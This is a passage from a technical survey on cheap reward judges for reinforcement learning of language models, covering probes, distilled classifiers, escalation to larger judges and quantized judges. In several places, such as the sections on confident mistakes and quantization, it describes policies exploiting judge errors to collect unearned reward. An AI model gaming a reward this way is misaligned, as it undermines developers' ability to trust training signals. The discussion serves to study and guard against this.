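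Fine-tuned written verdicts beat the probe on a second test, *PointRubric*, which Xie and colleagues built from general prompts, with exactly six criteria per prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter model got 90.2% of the weighted criteria right after fine-tuning, compared with 87.5% for the probe on the original model. Without fine-tuning, written verdicts got 51.8% and the "Yes" probability got 76.6%. A developer whose rubrics all share one simple format therefore has reason to try fine-tuning, while one whose rubrics vary should probably start with the probe.

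The probe also needs little data. It scored 0.767 on the science test after training on 50 questions with two answers each, 0.805 with 100 questions, and 0.834 with 1,000. Layers from the middle of the network onward worked about equally well, but averaging the hidden states of all tokens instead of using only the last token's lowered the score to 0.761.

### The probe as a reward

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts, with four responses per prompt, and changed only the judge between runs. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded the policies on 100 held-out prompts.

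| Judge during training | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The probe on the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the best policy, but that policy's interval overlaps heavily with that of the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its verdicts. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test prompts, not the variation between training runs. The result therefore supports little more than the claim that the small judge was about as good as the large one. The probe also had an advantage because GPT-4o both supplied its labels and graded the policies, while the 8-billion-parameter judge had learned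 nothing from GPT-4o.

The saving in judge time is far clearer. Judging took 25.0 hours with written verdicts and 2.3 hours with the probe, a ratio of 10.7. Many of the judge calls ran in parallel, so the whole run was only 21% shorter, taking 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes.

GPT-4o's labels for this probe covered 500 responses and 3,766 criteria and cost about $2.43. At the same rate, having GPT-4o judge all 25,600 responses in the 800 steps would have cost about $124. Distillation therefore saves little money in a run this small, and its main benefits are speed and a judge that the developer can keep. The saving grows in proportion to the size of the run, while the label cost stays fixed as long as the labels remain valid.

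Members of the research team also compared 100 pairs of answers in a blind test, with one answer in each pair from the untrained model and the other from the policy trained with the probe. They preferred the trained policy in 72 cases and the untrained model in 6, called 13 ties and were unsure about 9. This confirms that training improved the answers, but an untrained base model is a weak baseline. The test did not include the policy trained with written verdicts, so it does not show which judge was better.

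The 8-billion-parameter probe had agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers, but the policy trained with it scored lowest of the trained policies. In eight groups of responses saved at step 800, the probe scored every response above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. Xie and colleagues suggest that this left GRPO too little variation to learn from. The usual GRPO formula may worsen the problem, because dividing by such a small standard deviation turns meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. One answer from this policy repeated the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave it a zero.

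The 1.7-billion-parameter probe had a milder form of the same problem. Its average reward in the saved groups was 0.911, while GPT-4o gave the policy only 0.643 on the reserved prompts. The gap is only a rough warning because the prompts differ, but the sixth step of the procedure should catch gaps like this. Tuning the cutoff between yes and no would not help, because the reward uses the probability itself.

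### Eight small classifiers in place of a 32-billion-parameter judge

Roy Dipta and colleagues tested distillation with a more complicated reward. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives a claim and a document. It writes questions that break the claim into parts, answers them from the document, and decides whether the document supports the claim. Programs check the format and the final verdict. Qwen3-32B judges whether each question covers a single point and can be answered from the document, whether the answers are correct, and whether together they are enough to decide the claim.

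To replace this judge, Roy Dipta and colleagues trained eight classifiers, one for each narrow task, using about 1,200 to 250,000 labels per task saved from earlier calls to Qwen3-32B. All eight use ModernBERT-large, an encoder with about 400 million parameters that reads text without generating any. They differ only in their classifier heads and small sets of added weights. The researchers' total of 3.2 billion parameters includes the encoder eight times, but the classifiers share it, so storing them could take little more memory than storing the encoder once.

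| | Qwen3-32B judge | Eight small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and time | 2 H100 GPUs for 120 hours | 1 H100 GPU for 48 hours |
| GPU-hours | 240 | 48 |
| Accuracy on nine familiar test sets | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on CoverBench | 62.5% | 61.0% |
| Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact | 77.0% | 76.4% |

The nine familiar sets share sources with the training data, and the other two do not. Roy Dipta and colleagues point out that, on the familiar sets, policies trained with the small judges reached about 99% of the accuracy of those trained with the large one. But the untrained policy already scored 83.7% on these sets. Training with the large judge added 2.6 points, and training with the small ones added 2.1, about four fifths as much. On the two unfamiliar sets, the untrained policy averaged 68.5% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Training raised the average to 69.8% with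 the large judge and only to 68.7% with the small ones.

These differences come from one run of each kind. Roy Dipta and colleagues treat a change of 0.4 points on LLM-AggreFact as noise elsewhere in the paper, so the losses of 0.5 and 0.6 points may not be real. The reduction in computing is much too large to be noise, although the paper is inconsistent about the baseline. It also mentions runs of about 48 hours on four GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, which would make the reduction 75% instead of 80%.

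### When the small judge pays for itself

Training the eight classifiers took about 24 GPU-hours. If each later run costs 48 GPU-hours instead of 240, the totals for K runs are

$$\text{small judges: } 24 + 48K \qquad\qquad \text{large judge: } 240K$$

The two totals are equal at K = 24/192 = 0.125, so the small judges save compute overall once the first run is an eighth complete. One run takes 72 GPU-hours with the small judges, 70% less than the 240 with the large one, and the saving approaches 80% as the number of runs grows.

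This calculation assumes the labels already exist. They came from earlier calls to the 32-billion-parameter judge, which the 24 hours apparently do not include. A team without labels has to generate them, perhaps by using the large judge for the first run and saving its verdicts. The total is then 240 + 24 + 48(K − 1), or 216 + 48K.

| Runs | Large judge throughout | Small judges, labels already available | First run with the large judge, then small judges |
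|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 72 | No benefit |
| 2 | 480 | 120 | 312 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 264 | 456 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 504 | 696 |

Distillation still reduces the total cost from the second run onward, but the saving over two runs is 35% instead of 75%. In general, the break-even point is K = F/(C − c) runs, where F is the one-time cost of labels and training, C is the cost of a run with the large judge, and c is the cost of a run with the small one. F should include the staff time for building and testing the student, which can easily cost more than 24 GPU-hours.

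Refreshing the judge adds GPU time to every run. In the example, the large judge used one GPU for 120 hours, so relabeling a tenth of a run's output would take about 12 GPU-hours. With another 24 for retraining, each run would take 84 GPU-hours, 65% less than 240. A new subject or a new kind of rubric requires more GPU time, because the old labels may no longer help.

### Small judges that already exist

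A developer may be able to skip the labeling by using a small judge that someone else has trained. *Efficient Online RFT with Plug-and-Play LLM Judges* (June 2025) proposes adding a rank-16 LoRA adapter to a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and claims 96.2% accuracy on RewardBench.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

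$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many, so training them takes far less memory than training the whole model. The approach is well established. *EnGRICH* also trains its judge as an adapter on a frozen model, but at rank 128, which allows eight times as many new weights.

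*RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a judge prefers the better of two responses. Guessing scores 50%, and 96.2% means about one mistake in 26 pairs. If the figure is right, a small adapter is enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model the preferences in this test. The score doesn't show whether the judge can rank eight similar answers from one policy, or whether it will remain accurate once the policy starts to exploit its mistakes. The pairs have also been public since 2024, so later models may have learned from them.

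Even as a static score, the figure may not carry over to another test. According to Xu and colleagues, reward models trained on human preferences generalize poorly to unfamiliar inputs, and a judge built with an adapter may share that weakness. Models with similar averages can also have opposite weaknesses. In one of RewardBench's score tables, StableLM Zephyr 3B averages 86.3% and SteamSHP-large averages 85.8%. On one subset, StableLM Zephyr 3B scored 72.0% and SteamSHP-large scored 94.0%, while on another they scored 95.8% and 72.6%, respectively.

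Whether a judge can score single responses matters as much as its accuracy. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that judges were much worse at picking the best of several responses when they rated each one alone than when they compared pairs. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* lists uneven precision on single responses as a limitation of its judge. Xie and colleagues had a practical version of this problem with Rubric-RM, a judge that compares two responses against a rubric. On the science answers, the 8-billion-parameter version gave a readable verdict for only 40% of pairs, and 52% of those verdicts matched GPT-4o's preference. The 4-billion-parameter version did better, with 73% readable and 67% of those correct, but the 1.7-billion-parameter probe ranked 89% of all pairs correctly. Rubric-RM had not been trained on GPT-4o's labels for these questions, so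 its general ability may be better than these results suggest.

FARE-8B and FARE-20B, two open judges from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), are good candidates for a general-purpose reward. The paper tests them on seven benchmarks and as verifiers in reinforcement learning. For checking facts against a document, a specialized model is an alternative. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as its verifier because it is accurate on fact-checking benchmarks and needs little enough compute to use for rewards. Developers should pilot either kind on their own prompts, just as they would a newly trained student.

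### What the student inherits

The quality of the teacher's labels limits how good a judge the student can become through distillation. Random errors in the labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but consistent errors do not. If the teacher regularly accepts vague answers written in a confident tone, the student learns to treat that tone as a sign of quality, and more labels from the same teacher reinforce the mistake.

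On *PointRubric*, a person agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the weighted criteria in 100 responses, and most of the disagreements were about completeness, specificity and clarity. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o on 87.5%. If the two sets of disagreements were unrelated, the probe would agree with the person on about 81% of the criteria (0.909 × 0.875 + 0.091 × 0.125). Depending on how they overlap, the true figure could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The developer has to compare the probe directly with people to find it, because the probe's agreement with GPT-4o does not measure the errors they share.

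Students also perform worse on text unlike their training data. When Xie and colleagues added answers from Mistral and OLMo models to their science test, the probe's macro-F1 dropped from 0.835 to 0.741. Half of the answers in the enlarged test were the original ones, so the drop on the new answers was presumably larger. A student's performance can also drop within a single run as the policy's writing changes.

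Probes had mixed results on subjects they weren't trained on. A probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. But the science probe's total scores for medical answers, which are what GRPO uses, correlated more closely with GPT-4o's (0.79 against 0.62). On science, the medical probe did worse than the science probe on both measures. Each test had only 100 questions, and none involved training a policy on the new subject.

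A specialized judge can beat a general model on one benchmark but do worse than that model on other data. In tests by Roy Dipta and colleagues, MiniCheck-7B scored 80.3% on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark published with it, 5.4 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model not trained for the task. On the nine other sets of claims, MiniCheck-7B averaged 80.5%, 3.2 points below the same general model with a simple prompt.

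## Calling the large judge only for uncertain cases

A distilled judge is least reliable on text unlike its training data, so a developer may want to keep the large judge for those cases. This is called escalation, and one step of training with it runs as follows.

1. A cheap judge scores every response, or every pair of responses.
2. The program estimates how uncertain each score is. It can use the cheap judge's own probability, the spread between repeated scores, disagreement between several cheap judges, or the distance from the judge's training data.
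3. Cases above a set threshold go to a strong judge, whose verdict replaces the cheap one.
4. Once the last strong verdict arrives, the algorithm computes the advantages.

The idea of calling a stronger model only when needed comes from systems that answer users' questions. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) cites one such system, FrugalGPT, which queries models in order of increasing cost and stops when a scorer rates an answer as adequate. The same approach can use a judge that reasons at length as the strong judge and a non-reasoning judge as the less expensive one. *Reasoning Is Not Free* chooses between the two under a fixed budget, because reasoning helps most on difficult material such as mathematics and code.

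### What escalation can gain

Suppose a small judge is right 70% of the time overall, 60% on the most doubtful fifth of cases and 72.5% on the rest. A large judge is right 85% of the time throughout. If the large judge takes over the doubtful fifth, accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 85\% + 0.8 \times 72.5\% = 75\%$$

If the large judge instead takes over a random fifth of the cases, accuracy is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 70% = 73%. In general, the gain over using only the small judge is the share of cases sent to the large judge times the difference between the two judges' accuracy on those cases. That is 0.2 × 25 = 5 points for the uncertain fifth and 0.2 × 15 = 3 points for a random fifth.

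The doubtful cases may be hard for the large judge too. If it is right on 75% of them and on 87.5% of the rest, its average is still 85%, but sending it the doubtful fifth gives an overall accuracy of only 73%, no better than sending it a random fifth. A useful uncertainty estimate therefore has to find cases where the large judge does much better than the small one. A developer can check this before training by having both judges mark a few hundred labeled cases, sorting the cases by uncertainty and comparing the judges' accuracy within each fifth.

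Sending a fifth of the calls in the earlier $6,720 example to the large judge would cost $1,344, plus the cost of running the small judge. Waiting time may fall by less, because a large judge that reasons for 60 seconds can delay a training step by 60 seconds even if only one case needs it.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues built their router around their pairwise reward model, which compares two responses directly. The scores of ordinary reward models have no natural zero. Two models can therefore score the same response differently and still agree about every preference, so a gap between their scores does not necessarily indicate uncertainty. The difference in reward between two responses does not depend on where zero is set, and predicting the better response is a classification problem, for which methods of estimating uncertainty already exist.

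The method they chose, a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), needs only one model and one pass over each pair. It converts the model's hidden state for a pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ, from which it computes a raw preference g. After training, one more pass over the training data produces a matrix Σ that records which kinds of pair the data covered. For a new pair, the uncertainty u and the final preference p are

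$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{u}$$

with λ set to 10. The term φᵀΣφ is small for a pair that resembles many training pairs and large for an unfamiliar one. If it is 0.01, u is 1.05, and a raw preference of 2 becomes an 87% probability that the first response is better. If it is 0.08, u is 1.34 and the probability drops to 82%. With a threshold of 1.30, only the second pair goes to the large judge. Adding SNGP lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than one point on each of two benchmarks.

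A high u means that the reward model was trained on little data like this pair, which a stronger judge may be able to make up for. If u is low and g is near zero, the model was trained on similar pairs but still scores the two responses about equally. Xu and colleagues attribute that to real disagreement among people. If readers split evenly between two poems, for example, a stronger judge adds little more than another opinion. They therefore use u alone to decide when to call the stronger judge.

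This reading of g is not always right. An 8-billion-parameter model may also be undecided between two familiar-looking proofs because it cannot follow them, and a stronger judge could tell which is better. The experiments compared u only with random selection, so they do not show whether also sending close calls to the large judge would have helped.

### From pairwise verdicts to advantages

The training algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. With K responses and d_ij as the estimated reward difference between responses i and j, the advantage is

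$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d_{ij}$$

so the algorithm never needs a score for a single response. For confident pairs, d_ij comes from the reward model. For the rest, DeepSeek-R1 names a winner or declares a tie, which counts as +2, −2 or 0. A difference of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence.

Suppose the reward model puts response A ahead of B by 0.8, of C by 1.1 and of D by 0.5. A's advantage is the average of these margins, 0.8. If the comparison with D is uncertain and R1 prefers D, the 0.5 becomes −2 and A's advantage falls to −0.03. A single verdict from R1 can thus cancel the preference for a response, so the value assigned to these verdicts is an important setting.

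### Results against random routing

On RewardBench, Xu and colleagues compared the router with one that sent the same number of pairs to R1 at random.

| Pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

R1 also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so the router needed more time than random selection for the same number of calls. It still reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%. On ordinary chat, the combination reached 98.3%, more than two points above either judge alone, so the two judges must have made some different mistakes.

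The trained policy benefited much less. The chat benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Pairs sent to R1 during training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| 6.6%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| 9.0%, most uncertain | 28.9% | 26.34% |
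| 18.3%, most uncertain | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7% | 25.14% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 25.98% |

The router beat random selection in all six comparisons, but its 1.7-point gain on Arena-Hard over using no large judge is smaller than the intervals of about ±2 points. The policy trained with the fewest random calls tied for the best score on MT-Bench. These results only suggest that correcting the reward model's mistakes improves the policy, though there is good evidence that uncertainty identifies those mistakes. No run used R1 to judge every pair, so the size of the possible gain is unknown. Such a run would have needed about 117,000 verdicts, or just under ten hours at the service's limit of 200 requests per minute.

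A threshold chosen on a benchmark may not suit training. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to R1 but only 9.0% of training pairs. Each training batch had 1,536 pairs, of which 92 to 276 went to R1 depending on the threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during the run to keep the number of requests within the provider's limit.

### Escalating after a rule-based rejection

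If a rule-based checker rarely accepts wrong answers but often rejects right ones, only its rejections need to go to the large judge. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses to mathematics problems that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the responses were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those judged correct found one mistake. The checker had trouble mainly with answers that contained words, differed in formatting or used another notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality.

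These rejections hurt GRPO because they can leave a group with no accepted response. Early in one run, the checker found no correct response for 50% of prompts, while the language models found none for 35%. So for 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and replies "True" or "False". Xu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 159,000 labeled examples, half of which were correct answers. They also trained a version that reasons first, but found it too slow. TinyV runs only after the checker rejects a response, and they report that it adds 6% overhead to training.

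The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter policies on 5,000 problems. On a new test of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, TinyV raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 58.6% to 68.7% and that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 62.7% to 69.1%. Across three ordinary mathematics tests, the average gain was only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rule-based checker graded these ordinary tests, so correct answers in forms it doesn't recognize received no credit. The training problems also favored TinyV, because the researchers had selected ones on which the checker was known to make this mistake.

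This kind of escalation can only turn rejections into acceptances. Suppose a checker accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, so J is 0.60. If a second model recovers 80% of the missed correct answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones, the true-positive rate rises to 92%, the false-positive rate to 5%, and J to 0.87. That is a large improvement if the errors are random. But the second model introduces false positives that the policy could exploit.

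### Scoring several times with one judge

Better instructions and repeated scoring may be cheaper ways to improve a judge than sending uncertain cases to a larger one. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tests all three methods on 1,753 problems from RewardBench 2. The judge rates four responses separately from 1 to 10 and succeeds only if the best response scores higher than the other three. Lail and Markham added a one-sentence criterion for each subject, such as checking that the steps of a mathematical argument are valid, and averaged eight scores per response.

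| Method | Accuracy | Cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores and criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores and criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores and criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4, with more scores where the mini model's varied | 74.9% | 1.6 |
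| Weighted mix of both GPT models' scores | 80.2% | 6.1 |

The last two rows are forms of escalation, and simpler methods beat both at a lower cost. Lail and Markham also tried replacing the mini model's score with GPT-5.4's wherever the mini model's scores varied widely, but changing some of the four scores rarely changed the winner. The spread of a judge's scores only weakly predicted its errors, with an AUC of 0.60.

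The result is more compatible with Xu and colleagues' than it seems. With eight scores each, GPT-5.4 was only 2.3 points more accurate than its mini version, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Escalation gains little when the large judge is barely more accurate than the small one. R1, by contrast, led the small reward model by 5 points on RewardBench and by 20 on RM-Bench. The escalation results in the table also come from only about 340 problems, with intervals of more than 4 points either way.

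Much of the gain from repetition came from breaking ties, which count as failures in this test. For GPT-5.4, the share of problems with a tie for first place fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Fewer ties should also help GRPO, but the study did not train a policy.

Averaging three scores captured about 70% of the gain from averaging eight. If the service reads the prompt once and returns several verdicts, three scores per call would raise the bill in the $6,720 example to $8,640, and eight to $13,440. Averaging eight scores added 4.6 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, because the service's answers still varied. But averaging cannot correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

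Scoring each response separately creates another problem when only some responses in a GRPO group are escalated. If the large judge scores a point lower than the small one on average, escalated responses lose an average of one point relative to the others, whatever their quality. The developer has to align the two scales first or escalate whole groups. Xu and colleagues' pairwise verdicts avoid this problem because a preference between two responses does not depend on how strict the judge is.

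### Discarding disputed responses

Instead of paying for a third opinion, a developer can ignore the cases on which two judges disagree. Liu and colleagues had two judges rate every response against its rubric and measured the disagreement as

$$d = \frac{\text{highest rating} - \text{lowest rating}}{L - 1}$$

where L is the top of the rating scale. On a five-point scale, ratings of 5 and 3 give d = 0.5. If d exceeds a threshold, the program replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the undisputed responses in its group. The disputed response then has an advantage of zero. In a group with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and a disputed 0.9, the 0.9 becomes 0.6, and the policy learns only from the difference between the 0.8 and the 0.4.

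A policy trained on the average of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings scored 0.307 on HealthBench, below the 0.339 of the best policy trained with one judge. Discarding the roughly 5% of responses the judges disagreed on most raised the score to 0.347. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, and more weight given to the more confident one, the policy scored 0.330 without discarding and 0.364 with it. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers, but the method still ranked first when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded them. On GPQA Diamond, the best version of the method scored 0.412 and the best policy trained with one judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

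The medical result depends on the threshold for discarding responses, and scores showed no steady trend as that threshold changed. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with nothing discarded, 0.273 with 2% discarded, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. Discarding 2% of responses should hardly matter, so much of this variation probably comes from differences between training runs. Liu and colleagues also chose the threshold using part of the benchmark on which they report the main result, which favors their method. The gain a developer would see is probably smaller, and repeating the run with several seeds would give a better estimate of it.

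Discarding disputed cases requires running two judges on every response, so it saves money only if both are cheap. It also loses information when one judge is right. Liu and colleagues point out that a dispute may arise because one judge detected a safety problem that the other missed.

### Confident mistakes

Escalation cannot correct a mistake that the small judge makes with confidence, because the case never reaches the large judge. In the example where the doubtful fifth of cases is escalated, 25 of every 100 verdicts are still wrong. The large judge made 3 of those mistakes, and the small judge made the other 22 in cases that were not escalated. Xu and colleagues' results show the same limit. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the router reached 65.3% even at the setting that escalated the most cases, well below the 78.9% that R1 reached alone.

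Training is likely to make the reward model's confident mistakes more common, because the policy keeps the reward for them but loses it for many of the uncertain mistakes, which the large judge corrects. Measuring uncertainty by distance from the reward model's training data gives some protection, since a new exploit should differ from that data. It fails if the difference doesn't show up in the reward model's hidden state, as might happen with a wrong proof written in the style of a correct one.

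A strong judge may also repeat the cheap judge's mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, reports a study of rubric judging in which a fast model called Jev made confident errors, and 96% of the language models' verdicts on those cases were the same as Jev's. Some of those shared errors could be faulty labels, but otherwise escalating these cases would have achieved almost nothing. Cascades can still save money. The survey reports one that cut judging costs by 70% to 80% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades could match the best language-model judge in their setting for less than half its cost on seven sets of test cases, and for 5.6% of its cost on one, but seldom did much better than that judge. The saving disappears if the cheap judge is close to guessing. The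 survey describes one such case, in which the system had to escalate at least 92% of the items.

One safeguard is to also send the large judge a small random sample of the cases where the small judge is confident. With a sample of 400 and an error rate of 27.5%, the estimated error rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a serious decline in accuracy during training. If the two judges make the same mistakes, people or a different kind of judge have to check the sample instead.

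## Fitting the policy and the judge on limited hardware

Any judge that runs on the developer's own machines takes up GPU memory that the policy could use. An H100 has 80 GB, and the data structures needed to train the policy can exceed that on their own. The memory figures below are calculated unless a named study measured them.

### The memory budget

A weight in 16-bit precision takes 2 bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB of memory just to run. Training it takes far more, because the usual setup with Adam, the standard optimizer, stores five numbers for every weight.

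| Item | Bytes per weight | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| The weight itself, in 16 bits | 2 | 14 GB |
| Its gradient, which gives the direction of the update | 2 | 14 GB |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight, so that rounding does not erase small updates | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

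*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) states that full fine-tuning of a 7B model takes over 100 GB of memory. The KL penalty needs a frozen reference copy of the policy, which adds 14 GB, and a 32B judge adds 64 GB.

LoRA reduces the memory needed because the 14 GB of original weights stay frozen. The program switches the adapter on to run the policy and off to run the reference model. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion weights. At rank 16 it would have 44 million, which take 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each.

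| | Full training, 32B judge | LoRA, 1.7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and its training data | 112 GB | 14.7 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | None extra |
| Judge | 64 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Total | 190 GB | About 18 GB |

Both totals leave out several things. Activations are the intermediate results that training keeps in order to compute gradients. The key-value cache holds the model's internal record of the text so far, so that it need not reread everything for each new token. For T tokens of text, the cache takes

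$$M = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes} \times T$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so storing the keys and values for each token takes 131,072 bytes in 16-bit precision. Generating 64 responses of 1,024 tokens at once therefore needs 8.6 GB for keys and values. With responses of 16,384 tokens, the limit used in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), it needs 137 GB. A server can save memory by generating fewer responses at a time, but that takes longer.

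Many training programs also keep a second copy of the policy for generation. Liu and colleagues reserved 12% of each GPU's memory for this, or 9.6 of 80 GB, and their 4-billion-parameter policy filled about 8 GB of it. A second 7B copy would raise the smaller budget from 18 to 32 GB, too much for a 24 GB consumer card. Running a few steps with responses of the maximum length is the safest way to find peak memory use.

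### Storing the judge at lower precision

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 32-billion-parameter judge shrinks from 64 GB to 32 GB at 8 bits and to a little over 16 GB at 4 bits. Developers usually check that the judge's benchmark accuracy has not dropped, but this check can miss most of the change that quantization causes.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) compared 4-bit reward models with their 16-bit originals on 2,985 RewardBench pairs. The table gives results for two quantization methods. INT4-RTN rounds weights to evenly spaced values, while NF4 spaces the values to fit the weights' typical distribution.

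| Reward model | Accuracy, 16 bits | Accuracy, NF4 | Verdicts changed, NF4 | Verdicts changed, INT4-RTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.5% | 85.5% | 6.8% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4% | 88.4% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.1% | 91.1% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.2% | 92.3% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.9% | 94.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

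For the 1-billion-parameter model, NF4 changed 119 verdicts. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly moved.

Most changes occur where the judge was nearly undecided. If m is the difference between the two responses' scores at 16 bits, and σ is the typical size of the error that quantization adds to it, then treating the error as random noise gives

$$P(\text{verdict changes}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

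where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair whose scores differ by σ has a 16% chance of changing, and one whose scores differ by 2σ has a 2% chance. The formula overestimated the total number of changes in all 30 combinations of reward model and method. Small judges suffer more because more of their decisions are close. With NF4, 24.9% of comparisons fell within 2σ for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, against 7.0% for the 8-billion one.

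Generative judges were less predictable. INT4-RTN changed 6.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts. It changed 37.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's, compared with the 23.6% given by the formula.

Shewale and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. This was their closest test to training a policy against a quantized judge, which they did not do. Across six combinations, the 4-bit version picked a different answer text than the unquantized one in 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, excluding ties for first place. The final result differed in only 2.6% to 9.6% of problems, and most of the differences in accuracy were too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring for mathematics, but it is weak evidence about essays, which have no final result that two different texts could share.

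The effect on GRPO therefore remains an inference. If all the responses in a group are about equally good, quantization errors can determine their ranking, and GRPO would treat that noise as a real difference. The errors are also fixed for a given text, so a policy could learn to exploit them. In a test with wrong but persuasive solutions, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge was fooled on 10.5% of problems with INT4-RTN, up from 5.9%. An 8-billion-parameter judge showed no clear change, and NF4 made the judges in another model family harder to fool.

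Even so, a larger judge at 4 bits can be a better use of memory than a smaller one at 16 bits. The calculated memory use is under 3 GB for the 4-billion-parameter model in NF4 and 3.4 GB for the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The larger model was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the smaller one.

8-bit quantization is probably safer than 4-bit, though the evidence comes from chat models. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), 8-bit versions of three models shifted the measured rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, and all the intervals included zero. At 4 bits, one of the three shifted toward harmful output. A developer can test a judge directly by scoring a few hundred stored groups of responses at both precisions and comparing the advantages, since comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the 119 changed verdicts.

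The final score needs more precision than the rest of the judge. With 16-bit scores, 64 candidates received only 32 to 39 distinct values, and 12% to 15% of problems had a tie for first place. Computing just the last layer in 32 bits takes very little extra memory and should remove many of these ties.

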